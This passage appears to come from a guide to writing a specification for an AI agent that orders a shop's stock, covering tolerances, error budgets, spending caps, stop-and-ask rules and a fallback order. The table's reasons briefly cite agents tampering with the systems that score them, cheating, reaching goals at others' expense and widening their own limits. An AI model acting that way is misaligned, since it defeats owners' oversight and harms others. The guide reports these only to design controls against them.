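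### A specification for the stock agent

The table combines these ideas with the engineering methods. "Evidence" means tests of AI agents support the line, although the exact numbers are the shop's own. "Analogy" means the line is based on a practice from engineering, finance or software that still needs testing on agents like this one. "Choice" means the shop decides from its own costs.

| Item | Requirement | Reason | Basis |
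|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Sellable units in the building, once a week, just after staff shelve the delivery | Damaged goods or a different counting day would change the result | Analogy |
| Who measures | Shop staff, in a record the agent can read but not edit | Agents have tampered with the systems that score them | Evidence |
| Target and limits | 500 units, between 400 and 600 | Below about 370 the shelf could run empty, and above 600 storage costs too much | Choice |
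| Cost inside the limits | 0.1 × (stock − 500)² dollars a week | The agent would otherwise have no reason to avoid the edges | Analogy |
| Shares for random errors | Sales ±40 units, delivery date ±40, last count ±30 | These errors partly cancel | Analogy |
| Shares for the agent | Changes to the forecast ±14 units, rounding to full cases ±12, both enforced by software | The agent may always use its freedom in the same direction | Analogy |
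| Guard band | A week passes if the count is from 417 to 583 | Each count has a standard uncertainty of 10 units | Analogy |
| Conforming weeks | At least 99%, with a nine-week average from 476 to 524 | The average reveals a drift before the stock leaves its limits | Choice |
| Spending and side effects | At most 384 units a week from the approved supplier and $200 for special deliveries, returns and recounts; no other purchases or contracts | Agents have reached their goals at other people's expense | Evidence |
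| Reminders | Software sends the limits and the latest count with every request for an order | Models that received the target at every step followed it fairly well | Weak evidence |
| Conditions | Expected sales of 34 to 46 units a day, deliveries at most a day early or late, and a valid count | The shop has tested the agent only in such weeks | Analogy |
| Model | The version the shop tested, with new tests after any change | Versions from the same company cheat at very different rates | Evidence |
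| When to stop and ask | The conditions don't hold, or no permitted action should bring the next count to between 460 and 540 | A person can consider options that the agent doesn't have | Analogy |
| Who may change the limits | Only the owner, in a signed new version; the limits expire after 13 weeks unless the owner renews them | An agent that can widen its own limits has none | Analogy |

The shop adds the agent's own shares as in the worst case, which gives 14 + 12 = 26. The others combine to √(40² + 40² + 30²) = 64. The total is 90, which leaves 10 units in reserve. If busy weeks also tend to have late deliveries, the total stays within 100 as long as the correlation between the two is below about 0.43. With 30 weeks of records that show no correlation, the shop can be fairly confident that the true correlation is below that limit.

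If the agent always uses its full 26 units in the same direction, about 99.2% of counts should still pass. But the nine-week average would be near 474 or 526, so the owner would probably notice.

Writing the plan down also shows that the supplier's van is too small. It holds 300 units, but only 288 in full cases. After a count of 450, the agent needs 330 units to get back to 500. With deliveries of 288, the stock would rise by only 8 units a week and take more than six weeks to recover. The shop therefore has to arrange a van that carries 384 units before it can expect the agent to keep to these limits.

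Stopping isn't a safe default here either, because if the agent asks a question and nobody answers, no delivery comes and the stock falls from 500 to 220 in a week. So the specification needs a fallback. If the owner hasn't replied by the supplier's deadline, ordinary software sends a standing order of 288 units, unless the last valid count was above 600. The owner should test this fallback before relying on it.

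Under these rules, the bad week in which four small errors left the shop with 392 units would go differently. The agent would still order 288 units, and customers would still buy 44 a day. But when the delivery was more than a day late, the agent would have to report it. The owner could then pay $160 to have four more cases sent with it. That would bring the actual stock to 488 units, and even if the staff overlooked ten of them, the count of 478 would pass.
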